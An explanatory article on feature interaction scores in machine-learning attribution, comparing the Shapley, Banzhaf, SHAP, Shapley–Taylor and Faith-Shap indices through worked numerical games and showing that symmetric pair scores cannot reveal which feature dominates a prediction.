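# Symmetric feature interaction scores and what they hide about which feature dominates a prediction

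## What does a feature interaction score measure?

A feature interaction score measures how much a group of inputs to a machine-learning model, usually a pair, affects the model's output together, beyond their separate effects. The inputs, or features, might be the age and smoking status of an insurance customer, or the words of a film review. Interaction scores belong to feature attribution, a family of techniques that divide a single prediction of a trained model among its features.

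Most attribution techniques give each feature one score, which works badly when features depend on each other. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) considers the line "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", from a film review that a model classifies as negative. On its own, "not" carries hardly any sentiment. It matters because of its effect on "heartwarming" and "entertaining". *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses negation as a test case. It argues that a sentiment model that handles negation properly should show an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and that a network with no detectable interaction of this kind needs fixing.

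### From one prediction to a game

The usual way to find out which features matter to a prediction is to remove some of them and see how the model's behaviour changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods work this way. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they record (such as the probability of the predicted class or the model's error), and how they summarise the results as scores.

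The first two of these choices define a game v. For every subset S of the features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S keep their actual values. The term "game" comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is what a coalition S of players earns; here the features are the players. Many researchers also subtract the output with all features removed, so that v of the empty set is 0. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (Lu, Ma and Zhang, 2023) does this for text. A game on n features has 2ⁿ values, which is over a million for a sentence of 20 words.

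Most models can't run with inputs missing, so something has to stand in for the removed features. That something is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the common choices. With a fixed baseline b, such as zeros, an average value or a padding symbol, the game is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where f is the model, x is the input and S̄ stands for the removed features. A marginal baseline draws the removed features at random from data, with no regard to the kept ones, and averages the model's outputs. A conditional baseline draws them from the distribution they have given the kept ones, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

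An example from Lu and colleagues makes the difference concrete. Keep the first four words of "the issue of faith is not explored deeply". Random replacement can produce "the issue of faith time changer may not", which resembles nothing the model ever saw in training. A language model that continues from the kept words might produce "the issue of faith is not very important". This is much more natural, but the kept words now influence the replacements, so v(S) partly reflects what usually follows those words, on top of what the classifier does with them. (Lu and colleagues note that both approaches still force the classifier to extrapolate to some unfamiliar text.)

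According to Sarpong and Commey, the marginal and conditional games agree only when the features are independent of one another. Other games are causal, such as the one in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026), which uses the expected outcome if someone forced the features in S to take their observed values and let the other variables respond. An interaction score is therefore a property of the game, and two people who explain the same prediction of the same model with different baselines can correctly report different interactions.

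### The Shapley value

Once there is a game, the standard score for a single feature is the Shapley value. Start with every feature removed and put the features back one at a time in some order. Credit each feature with the change in v at the moment it enters. A feature's credit depends on which features came before it, so average over all possible orders. For feature i this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

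where N is the set of all n features. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S precede i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. In any one order the credits add up to the whole change from the empty set to the full input, so the Shapley values do too.

This average hides how much a feature's contribution varies. A feature that contributes 0.5 in every order gets the same Shapley value as one that contributes 1 in half of the orders and nothing in the other half. Interaction scores are meant to recover some of this information.

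### The second difference and the pure interaction term

Take two features i and j, and some set T of other features held present. Without j, adding i changes the output by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). With j already there, adding i changes it by v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j}). The second difference is the latter minus the former:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

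This second difference is zero if j doesn't change i's contribution. Exchanging i and j only swaps the two middle terms, so it also equals the change in j's contribution when i is present. Most named interaction indices are different ways to average second differences over the possible sets T. In a game with only two features, T can only be empty, so there is nothing to average.

A related quantity, the pure interaction term m(S), isolates what appears only once every member of a group is there:

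$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) call this the Möbius transform in *Faith-Shap*, and in game theory it is also called the Harsanyi dividend. It is useful because v(S) equals the sum of m(R) over all subsets R of S, so the terms rebuild the game exactly. For example, v(A, B) is the sum of the empty-set value, a term for A alone, a term for B alone, and a term for the pair.

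With only two features, A and B, their pure interaction term m(A, B) equals their second difference. When a third feature C is held present, the second difference becomes m(A, B) + m(A, B, C), so it can include effects that require all three features.

### What the sign means

People generally read a positive score as synergy, meaning that the features contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and a negative score as redundancy. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) illustrates synergy with latitude and longitude, which give an exact position only in combination. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states both readings as a rule.

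The rule for negative values is too simple, because a negative interaction can arise in two ways. Two words with the same meaning produce one because their effects overlap, so the second adds little to the first. A negative interaction also arises when one feature suppresses the other, switching off its effect without replacing it. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that existing interaction scores don't distinguish these two cases. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) object more generally to inferring cooperation from one signed number per pair, arguing that this mixes up a feature's unique, redundant and synergistic contributions.

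The usual reading of the sign assumes that both features raise the output. If each of two features alone lowers the output by 0.6, and both together also lower it by 0.6, they overlap completely, yet their interaction is −0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = +0.6. The sign can also depend on the baseline. If a model multiplies its two inputs and both are 1, the second difference is 1 against a baseline of (0, 0) but 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1 against a baseline of (0, 2).

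### Three games with the same interaction

In an example with two features, A and B, the output is 0 with neither present, 0.6 with only A, 0.1 with only B, and 0.9 with both. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.2.

The two features can enter in either order. If A enters first, it contributes 0.6, and if it enters second, it contributes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. B contributes 0.1 when first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 when second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.9, as they should. Each Shapley value is the feature's value on its own plus half of the interaction.

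Now swap the two single-feature values, and then make them equal:

| Game | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Interaction | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stronger | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B stronger | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Equal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The interaction is 0.2 each time. The single-feature values affect it only through their sum, so any split of 0.7 between A and B would produce the same score. Someone who sees only the 0.2 can't tell which feature is stronger, or whether either is.

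### Two meanings of "A dominates B"

Dominance can mean that feature A has a larger effect of its own than feature B. Shamail and McWhite (2025) use the word this way in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*. They add features to a model in random orders, record how much each addition reduces the prediction error, and call a feature dominant if it consistently contributes more. In one synthetic test, the target equals the first feature, and the second feature is a noisy copy of the first feature's cube. The first reduces the error by about 0.4 on average and the second by about 0.35.

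"Effect of its own" could mean either of two effects that Oh distinguishes: a feature's standalone effect (add it to the baseline) or its in-context effect (remove it from the full input). In the first game above, A's effects are 0.6 standalone and 0.8 in context, while B's are 0.1 and 0.3. A's effect is 0.5 larger than B's by either measure. The two measures give the same gap in every two-feature game because the interaction shifts both features' effects by the same amount.

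The other meaning is that B no longer matters once A is present. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) calls this directional redundancy. In its example, a recurrent neural network classifies the sentence "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. By the paper's measure, "surprisingly" has no influence when "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present.

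A game with this structure has v(A) = 0.9, v(B) = 0.4 and v(A, B) = 0.9. B adds 0.4 alone but nothing once A is present, while A adds 0.9 alone and 0.5 once B is present. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.4, so each feature adds 0.4 less when the other is present. That is all of B's contribution but less than half of A's. The second difference measures the size of this loss, whereas dominance by removal depends on how much each feature still adds when the other is present.

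Other games with an interaction of −0.4 have different structures. If the single-feature values are swapped, B removes A's effect. If both are 0.65 and v(A, B) is still 0.9, neither feature fully removes the other's effect, because each still adds 0.25 to the other. If v(A), v(B) and v(A, B) are all 0.4, each feature removes the other's effect completely.

Shapley values alone also don't show whether one feature removes another's effect. In the game where A removes B's effect, A's Shapley value is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and B's is 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0. These are the same values as in the first game, where A's presence tripled B's contribution. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can add nothing once all the others are present and still receive a positive Shapley value, because it contributes in other contexts.

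A different feature can dominate under each of the two meanings. Let v(A) = 0.1, v(B) = 0.6 and v(A, B) = 0.1. B has a much larger standalone effect and a larger Shapley value (0.3 against −0.2), but A removes B's effect entirely. A is roughly like the word "not", which has little effect alone but can cancel the effect of a strong neighbouring word.

In a two-feature game, v(A) and v(B) can be recovered by subtracting half of the interaction from each feature's Shapley value. In the removal game, the interaction is −0.4, so v(A) is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and v(B) is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Shamail and McWhite likewise say that a user of interaction scores can find the dominant feature, meaning the one with the larger effect, by comparing the individual scores. With more features this recovery generally fails, because each Shapley value and each pair score is an average over many contexts, and B may lose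 its effect in some of them and keep it in others.

Critics of symmetric scores, which stay the same when the two features swap places, want the interaction score itself to be asymmetric. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) argues that symmetric scores miss imbalanced relationships between features. Lu and colleagues give the example of a review classified as negative, in which "funny" alone counts against that classification while "not" and "funny" together have a positive interaction. They infer that the influence of "not" on "funny" must differ from the influence of "funny" on "not". That doesn't follow if influence means the change in one word's contribution when the other is present, because with the same surrounding words this change is the same in both directions. The two words may well differ in other kinds of dominance, such as how much each contributes to begin with or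 how much of that contribution remains when the other word is present.

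## How do the main indices score pairs and larger groups?

In a model with many features, a pair has a separate second difference for every set of other features that could be present. An interaction index combines these differences into one number. The well-known indices weight them differently, and only some require the scores for single features and groups to add up to the model's output.

All of the indices can be applied to the same small game with three features. Its only nonzero pure interaction terms (the parts of the output that require every member of a group to be present) are m(1) = 0.5, m(1, 2) = 0.3 and m(1, 2, 3) = 0.3. Adding up the terms inside each subset gives v(1) = 0.5, v(1, 2) = 0.8, v(1, 3) = 0.5, v(1, 2, 3) = 1.1 and 0 for every other subset. Feature 3 therefore changes the output only when features 1 and 2 are both present.

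Each pair has two second differences here, because the remaining feature can be absent or present:

| Pair | Remaining feature absent | Remaining feature present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 0.6 |
| (1, 3) | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1.1 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 0.3 |
| (2, 3) | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1.1 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3 |

### The Shapley interaction index

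The oldest index, and still the usual reference point, is the Shapley interaction index. For a pair it is

$$I(i,j) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

These weights give every possible size of T the same total weight and split it evenly among the sets of that size. With three features, T is either empty or contains only the remaining feature, so both second differences get weight 1/2. The pair (1, 2) scores (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45, and the other two pairs score (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15 each.

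Dhamdhere and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that looks more like the Shapley value. It joins i and j into one block, puts the block and the other features in a random order, and records the second difference given the features that come before the block. The index is the average of these differences over all orders. In the example, feature 3 comes before the block (1, 2) in half of the orders.

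The index comes from game theory, where it was meant to show whether a player with a high Shapley value does well alone or only with certain other players. Owen was the first to define it for pairs, according to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. Owen's work predates the 1999 paper *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, in which Grabisch and Roubens wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction before. The index was long used mainly in multicriteria decision making, where the "players" are criteria that may overlap.

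*Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) also supplied the tool that makes the indices easiest to compare. The multilinear extension of a game extends v from subsets to probabilities by giving the expected value of v when each feature is present independently with its own probability. In these terms, the Shapley interaction index of a pair is its expected second difference when q is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and every other feature is included independently with probability q.

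### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index, which Roubens introduced, fixes q at 1/2. Every set of other features gets the same weight:

$$I_B(i,j) = \frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

With three features, the Banzhaf index uses the same weights as the Shapley interaction index, so the pair scores are again 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15. The weights differ more as the number of features grows, because most subsets of a large set are medium-sized. With 20 features, the second difference with no other features present has a weight of 1/19 in the Shapley interaction index but 1/262,144 in the Banzhaf index.

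Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue for the Banzhaf index in machine learning because its scores stay consistent when features merge. For example, one text parser may keep "isn't" as a single token, while another splits it into "is" and "n't". Under a property called generalized 2-efficiency, the scores of the two pieces add up to the score of the merged token. The pieces' interaction scores with other features add up in the same way.

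A feature's Banzhaf value is its average contribution over all subsets of the other features. In the example, this is 0.725 for feature 1 and 0.225 for feature 2. If a parser merged the two, the merged feature would contribute 0.8 without feature 3 and 1.1 with it. Its Banzhaf value would be the average, 0.95, which equals the sum of the two separate values. The Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1, but the merged feature's Shapley value is 0.95. The choice of parser therefore affects Shapley-based credit even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

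Banzhaf scores, however, don't add up to the prediction. Even the single-feature values, 0.725, 0.225 and 0.075, sum to 1.025 rather than 1.1.

### What the axioms settle

Researchers usually defend an index with axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable score should have. Grabisch and Roubens start with three and show how much each one determines:

- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs, and scaling the game scales the scores. This makes a group's score some weighted sum of the values v(T), with any weights at all.
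- Dummy: if a feature adds the same amount to every set, every group of two or more that contains it scores 0. The weights on v(T ∪ {i, j}), v(T ∪ {i}), v(T ∪ {j}) and v(T) must then be equal in size with alternating signs, so the score of a pair becomes a weighted sum of second differences.
- Symmetry: relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else. The weights can then depend only on how many features there are in T, in the group and in the whole game.

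All the indices in this section satisfy these three axioms, which is why they look so alike. The three axioms don't determine how much weight each size of T gets. For single features, adding a fourth axiom, efficiency, determines the weights. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅), and only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. For interactions, Tsai and colleagues explain that the same four axioms still allow many different indices.

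Grabisch and Roubens closed the gap instead with a recursive axiom, which defines the interaction of i and j as the score of i in a game where j is always present, minus the score of i in a game where j is always absent. In the example, when feature 2 is always present, feature 1 adds 0.8 without feature 3 and 1.1 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.95. When feature 2 is absent, feature 1 adds 0.5 either way, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The difference is 0.45, which matches the index. The axiom extends to larger groups one member at a time, so the choice of a single-feature score determines the scores for all pairs and larger groups. The Shapley value leads to the Shapley interaction index, and the Banzhaf value to the Banzhaf interaction index.

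Tsai and colleagues argue that the recursive axiom is much less natural than the others. They think it is there to guarantee a unique answer, possibly at the expense of other desirable properties. On a poster for the same work, they claim that it has "almost no physical meaning". Fujimoto and colleagues similarly called it technical and "tailor-made".

This criticism seems too harsh for pairs, because asking how much more i gets when j is present is sensible and close to what most people mean by interaction. Fujimoto and colleagues also derive both indices without the recursive axiom, from a consistency condition on groups of players that have no effect until all of them are present. So rejecting the axiom isn't enough to reject either index.

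Tsai and colleagues' more serious complaint is that the Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. The Shapley values in the example (0.75, 0.25 and 0.1) already sum to 1.1. Adding the pair scores brings the total to 1.85, so the full list of scores does not divide up the prediction.

### SHAP interaction values

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) restored the sum by subtracting the interactions from the single-feature scores. They wanted to separate a feature's main effect from its interactions within one prediction, which ordinary attributions merge into a single number. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the change as a move from a vector of attributions to a matrix.

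Each off-diagonal entry of the matrix is half of the Shapley interaction index, so each pair appears twice:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(i,j), \qquad \Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Phi_{ij}.$$

In the example, the entry for features 1 and 2 is 0.225, and the other two pairs have entries of 0.075. The main effect of feature 1 is 0.75 − 0.225 − 0.075 = 0.45. Feature 2 has 0.25 − 0.225 − 0.075 = −0.05, and feature 3 has 0.1 − 0.075 − 0.075 = −0.05. The whole matrix sums to 1.1. (Anyone who compares software output with published values of the Shapley interaction index should check for this factor of two.)

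Under this method, "main effect" loses its plain meaning. Features 2 and 3 never lower the output of this game, whatever else is present, yet their main effects are negative. This happens because each of the three pairs receives half of the three-way term of 0.3. The pairs therefore receive 0.45 in total, and the main effects have to offset the extra 0.15.

Dhamdhere and colleagues raise this problem with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Most people would expect main effects of 1. The subtraction leaves 1 − c/6, which is negative if c is above 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own formula gives 1 − c/6, and only this value makes the scores add up.)

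### Shapley–Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose replacing the recursive axiom with efficiency. The user of their Shapley–Taylor index picks an order k, the largest group size to report, and the scores for all groups up to that size sum to v(N) − v(∅). Because efficiency doesn't determine a unique index, they add an interaction distribution axiom, under which a pure interaction among several features contributes nothing to the scores of smaller groups of those features, unless those groups are of size k.

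For k = 2, a single feature's score is just its standalone effect, v(i) − v(∅). The score of a pair is

$$I_{ST}(i,j) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

In each random order, i and j stay separate this time, and T is the set of features that come before both. Feature 3 comes before both 1 and 2 in a third of all orders, so the pair (1, 2) scores (2/3)(0.3) + (1/3)(0.6) = 0.4. The other two pairs each score (1/3)(0.3) = 0.1. The single-feature scores are 0.5, 0 and 0, and all the scores sum to 1.1.

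This result is easy to read because feature 1 gets what it does alone and the three-way term is split equally among the three pairs, 0.1 each. However, single-feature scores ignore everything a feature does in combination with others. Tsai and colleagues show how misleading the scores can be with a game of 11 workers. One worker alone produces nothing. A team of two or more produces 1 unit per member, minus a loss of p for every pair in the team. With p = 0.2, the full team produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. All of the Shapley–Taylor scores are then 0, although many smaller teams are productive and each additional pair reduces output by 0.2. With p = 0.1, each pair gets a score of +0.1, so an interaction that is harmful in nearly every team looks helpful.

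The interaction distribution axiom has another effect that Patel and colleagues consider a flaw. In a model that consists only of c·x₁x₂x₃, the pair (1, 2) scores c/3 when k = 2 but 0 when k = 3, however large c is. They argue that the score of a pair should grow with c. For Dhamdhere and colleagues the 0 is intentional, because an explanation that reports triples can put all of c there. (Patel and colleagues give the Banzhaf score of this pair as c, but their formula yields c/2.)

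### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues take a different route to a unique index, which they call Faith-Shap. They treat the scores as coefficients of a simplified model. For any subset S, adding up the scores of all the groups inside S should come close to v(S). This is their faithfulness requirement. Formally, the scores minimise

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{R \subseteq S,\ |R| \le k}E(R)\Bigr)^2,$$

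where E(R) is the score of group R and the weights μ(S) say how much each subset matters. The authors prove that only one choice of weights gives scores that satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. The weights are proportional to (n − 1)/[C(n, |S|)·|S|·(n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size, and they are infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces an exact match there. With k = 1 the result is the Shapley value.

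The minimiser has a closed form in terms of pure interaction terms. For k = 2 and three features, each pair gets its own term plus half of the three-way term, and each single feature gets its own term minus a sixth of the three-way term. This gives 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 for the pair (1, 2) and 0.15 for each of the other two pairs. The single features get 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, −0.05 and −0.05. The pairs sum to 0.75 and the single features to 0.35, for a total of 1.1.

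The fit is exact for the empty and full sets and off by 0.05 for each of the other six subsets. For features 1 and 2 together, for example, the fitted value is 0.45 − 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.85, while the true value is 0.8. Adding up the Shapley–Taylor scores in the same way gives exact values for single features but is off by 0.1 for every pair.

Faith-Shap works much better for the 11 workers. Each worker gets about 0.95 in both versions, and each pair gets −0.091 when p = 0.1 and −0.191 when p = 0.2, both close to the true effect of −p.

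But a good overall fit doesn't guarantee readable scores. Faith-Shap again gives negative terms for features 2 and 3, and it agrees with SHAP interaction values in every game with three features. Faithfulness is an additional requirement, like the recursive axiom, and someone who wants to know what a feature does on its own has no particular reason to want the best quadratic fit.

Efficiency doesn't guarantee intuitive pair scores, either. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving every pair a score of 0 in majority games, where the output is 1 if at least half of the features are present, although no single feature can produce that output alone. With three features, a pair's second difference is +1 when the remaining feature is absent and −1 when it is present, and these cancel. Faith-Shap weights these differences in the same way, so it also gives each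 pair 0, and it gives each single feature 1/3. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0.

The results for the running example are:

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index, with Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| Banzhaf interaction index, with Banzhaf values | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.775 |
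| SHAP interaction values, both halves added | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.1 |

### Why the indices drift apart

Three features are too few to show how much the indices can disagree. In general, every pair score above is an expected second difference in which each other feature is present with probability q, as in Owen's construction, and the indices differ only in how q is chosen. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove this for Shapley–Taylor, and for the other indices it follows from their formulas.

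Suppose the model contains a pure interaction among t features, and i and j are two of them. The second difference of i and j includes this term only if the other t − 2 members are all present, which has probability q^(t−2). Averaging over q gives the fraction of the term that each pair receives:

| Index | How it chooses q | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | uniformly from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
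| Banzhaf interaction index | always 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | density 2(1 − q), favouring small q | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | density 6q(1 − q), favouring middling q | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 |

Setting q to 0 gives the pair's own pure interaction term, and setting it to 1 gives the second difference with everything else present. Fujimoto and colleagues count both as interaction indices. They also cover the rarer chaining interaction index, which for pairs favours large q, whereas Shapley–Taylor favours small q.

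An interaction among 10 features contains 45 pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair one ninth of the interaction's size, so the pair scores add up to 5 times that size. They add up to less than a fifth of it under the Banzhaf index and exactly all of it under Shapley–Taylor. Under Faith-Shap, they add up to about 2.45 times the interaction's size, and negative single-feature terms cancel the surplus of 1.45. If a model has no interactions among more than two features, all four indices give the same pair scores, so disagreement between them indicates larger interactions.

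### Scores for three or more features

For a larger group, the second difference generalises to a difference of differences. Take the second difference of i and j with feature k present and subtract the second difference with k absent. In the example this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the pair (1, 2) and feature 3. Starting from the pair (1, 3) and feature 2 gives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and the starting pair never matters. Written out for a group S of any size,

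$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T \cup L).$$

The Shapley interaction index of a feature group S averages the discrete derivative with respect to S over all sets T of features outside S. With n features in total, each T gets the weight |T|!(n − |S| − |T|)!/(n − |S| + 1)!. The Banzhaf interaction index averages the same derivative but gives every T the equal weight 1/2^(n−|S|).

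Scores for larger groups are harder to interpret than pair scores. Fujimoto and colleagues note that a score of 0 only rules out a simultaneous interaction of the whole group, and the pairs inside it may still interact strongly. The sign can also be confusing. In the majority game with three features, the triple scores 1 − 3 = −2, even though the output never exceeds 1 and never falls when a feature is added. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that in larger majority games, the sum of all Shapley interaction indices grows in magnitude without bound and keeps switching sign as features are added.

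Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended SHAP interaction values to larger groups in a way that keeps the total fixed. They call the result n-Shapley values, and other researchers use the name k-SII. (Their n is the maximum group size, which is k here.) The method starts from the Shapley values and raises the maximum size one step at a time. Groups of the new maximum size get their Shapley interaction index, and every smaller group S gets a correction:

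$$\Phi^{k}_S = \Phi^{k-1}_S + B_{k-|S|}\sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus S,\ |K| = k-|S|} I(S \cup K).$$

The B's are Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6. For k = 2, the formula subtracts half of each pair score from the score of each feature in the pair, which reproduces the SHAP main effects.

At k = 3 in the example, the triple gets 0.3. Each pair loses half of that, so the scores 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15 become 0.3, 0 and 0. Each single feature gains a sixth of it, so 0.45, −0.05 and −0.05 become 0.5, 0 and 0. These are the pure interaction terms that defined the game, and the strange negative main effects are gone. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the scores always match these terms once k reaches the number of features. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap also give the same terms at that k.

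They also prove that if a model's largest interaction involves k features, the scores of order k from all three methods already recover its components correctly. But k may be large in real models. A random forest they trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high order, so its pair scores would contain pieces of many larger interactions.

With efficient indices, the score of a pair depends on whether the report also scores larger groups. The Shapley–Taylor score of (1, 2) is 0.4 when the report stops at pairs and 0.3 when it includes triples. The Shapley interaction index of the pair is 0.45 in both cases.

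### What the scores cost to compute

Computing exact scores for an arbitrary model requires all 2ⁿ values of the game, and with a random baseline each value takes several runs of the model. Finding these values takes most of the computation, but it only has to be done once because all the indices above can use the same values.

Exact Shapley values can be computed faster for some models, including tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. When a tree splits on a removed feature, the algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. It tracks all feature subsets at once as it moves down the tree, which reduces the computation time from O(TL2^M) to O(TLD²), where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves, D the maximum depth and M the number of features. In their test, explaining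 one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

To compute interactions, the algorithm runs once with feature j fixed as present and once with j fixed as absent, and the second result is subtracted from the first. This applies the recursive axiom. Repeating it for every feature takes O(TMLD²) time, so the full matrix for that model would need around 200 runs, or very roughly 16 seconds.

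According to Witter and colleagues, exact computation is generally feasible only when the model has structure of this kind. Their 2026 survey of existing methods lists TreeSHAP-IQ, a more recent extension of the tree approach, along with exact algorithms for linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. They add a method for causal games, in which forcing one variable to a value can make forcing others redundant. Subsets with the same effect need only one evaluation, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of distinct cases. That number ranges from n to 2ⁿ, depending on the causal graph, and was typically below the maximum for the graphs they learned from real data. They also adapt the method to Shapley interaction indices.

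When a model has no structure to exploit, people approximate the scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest averaging second differences over a random sample of orders. For their text models, they took a cruder approach, using a fast attribution method to pick out a few influential words and computing exact interactions only among those. This would miss a word that matters only through its interactions if the fast method gave it a low score.

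Because Faith-Shap is defined as a regression, it can instead fit its coefficients to a sample of subsets. With 20 features and k = 2, there are 211 coefficients (a constant, 20 single features and 190 pairs), and including triples raises this to 1,351. An ordinary regression needs at least one model evaluation per coefficient, and that minimum is far below the million or so evaluations that exact scores need.

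Sampling errors get sharply worse for larger groups, as *TN-SHAP-G* notes. This 2026 method is for models that take graphs, such as molecules, as input. It evaluates the model on a limited number of subsets, uses the results to train a compact substitute for the game, and computes the indices exactly from that substitute. On small molecular graphs, about 50 evaluations were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values, while sampling methods such as SHAP-IQ needed 10 to 100 times more evaluations. Those figures are for single-feature values. Pair scores come from the same substitute without further model runs, but their accuracy depends on how well it fits the game, and the compact form works best when interactions are mostly between neighbouring nodes.

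## Why do both features get the same credit?

The claim that interaction scores treat both features alike can mean any of three things. The first is that a pair's score doesn't change when its two features swap places. The second is the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for features that have identical roles in the game. The third is that some methods divide a group's interaction equally among its members. These claims have different justifications, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

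### Swapping the two features

A second difference stays the same when i and j swap places, so j changes i's contribution by exactly as much as i changes j's. This is the discrete version of the calculus rule that the order of differentiation doesn't matter in a mixed second derivative of a smooth function. Since T contains neither i nor j, any weighted average of second differences over the sets T also stays the same when i and j swap.

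Both features get the same credit because removing either one changes the other's Shapley value by the same amount. In the three-feature game used to compare the indices, feature 1's value falls from 0.95 to 0.5 without feature 2, and feature 2's falls from 0.45 to 0 without feature 1. Both drop by 0.45, although feature 1 keeps more than half of its value and feature 2 loses all of it.

Lundberg and colleagues compute SHAP interaction values for trees with this kind of subtraction, one feature at a time. The swap argument explains their observation that the table always comes out symmetric even though the procedure doesn't seem to enforce this.

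### What the symmetry axiom requires

The symmetry axiom for interactions in Tsai and colleagues' work applies to features i and j if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither. It requires T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j} to have the same score for every group T that contains neither feature, up to the largest group size that the index reports. So i and j get equal single-feature scores (when T is empty), and the pairs (i, k) and (j, k) get equal scores for any other feature k (when T = {k}).

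The axiom doesn't cover the pair (i, j), because T can't contain either feature. It compares different groups and doesn't determine how credit divides within a group.

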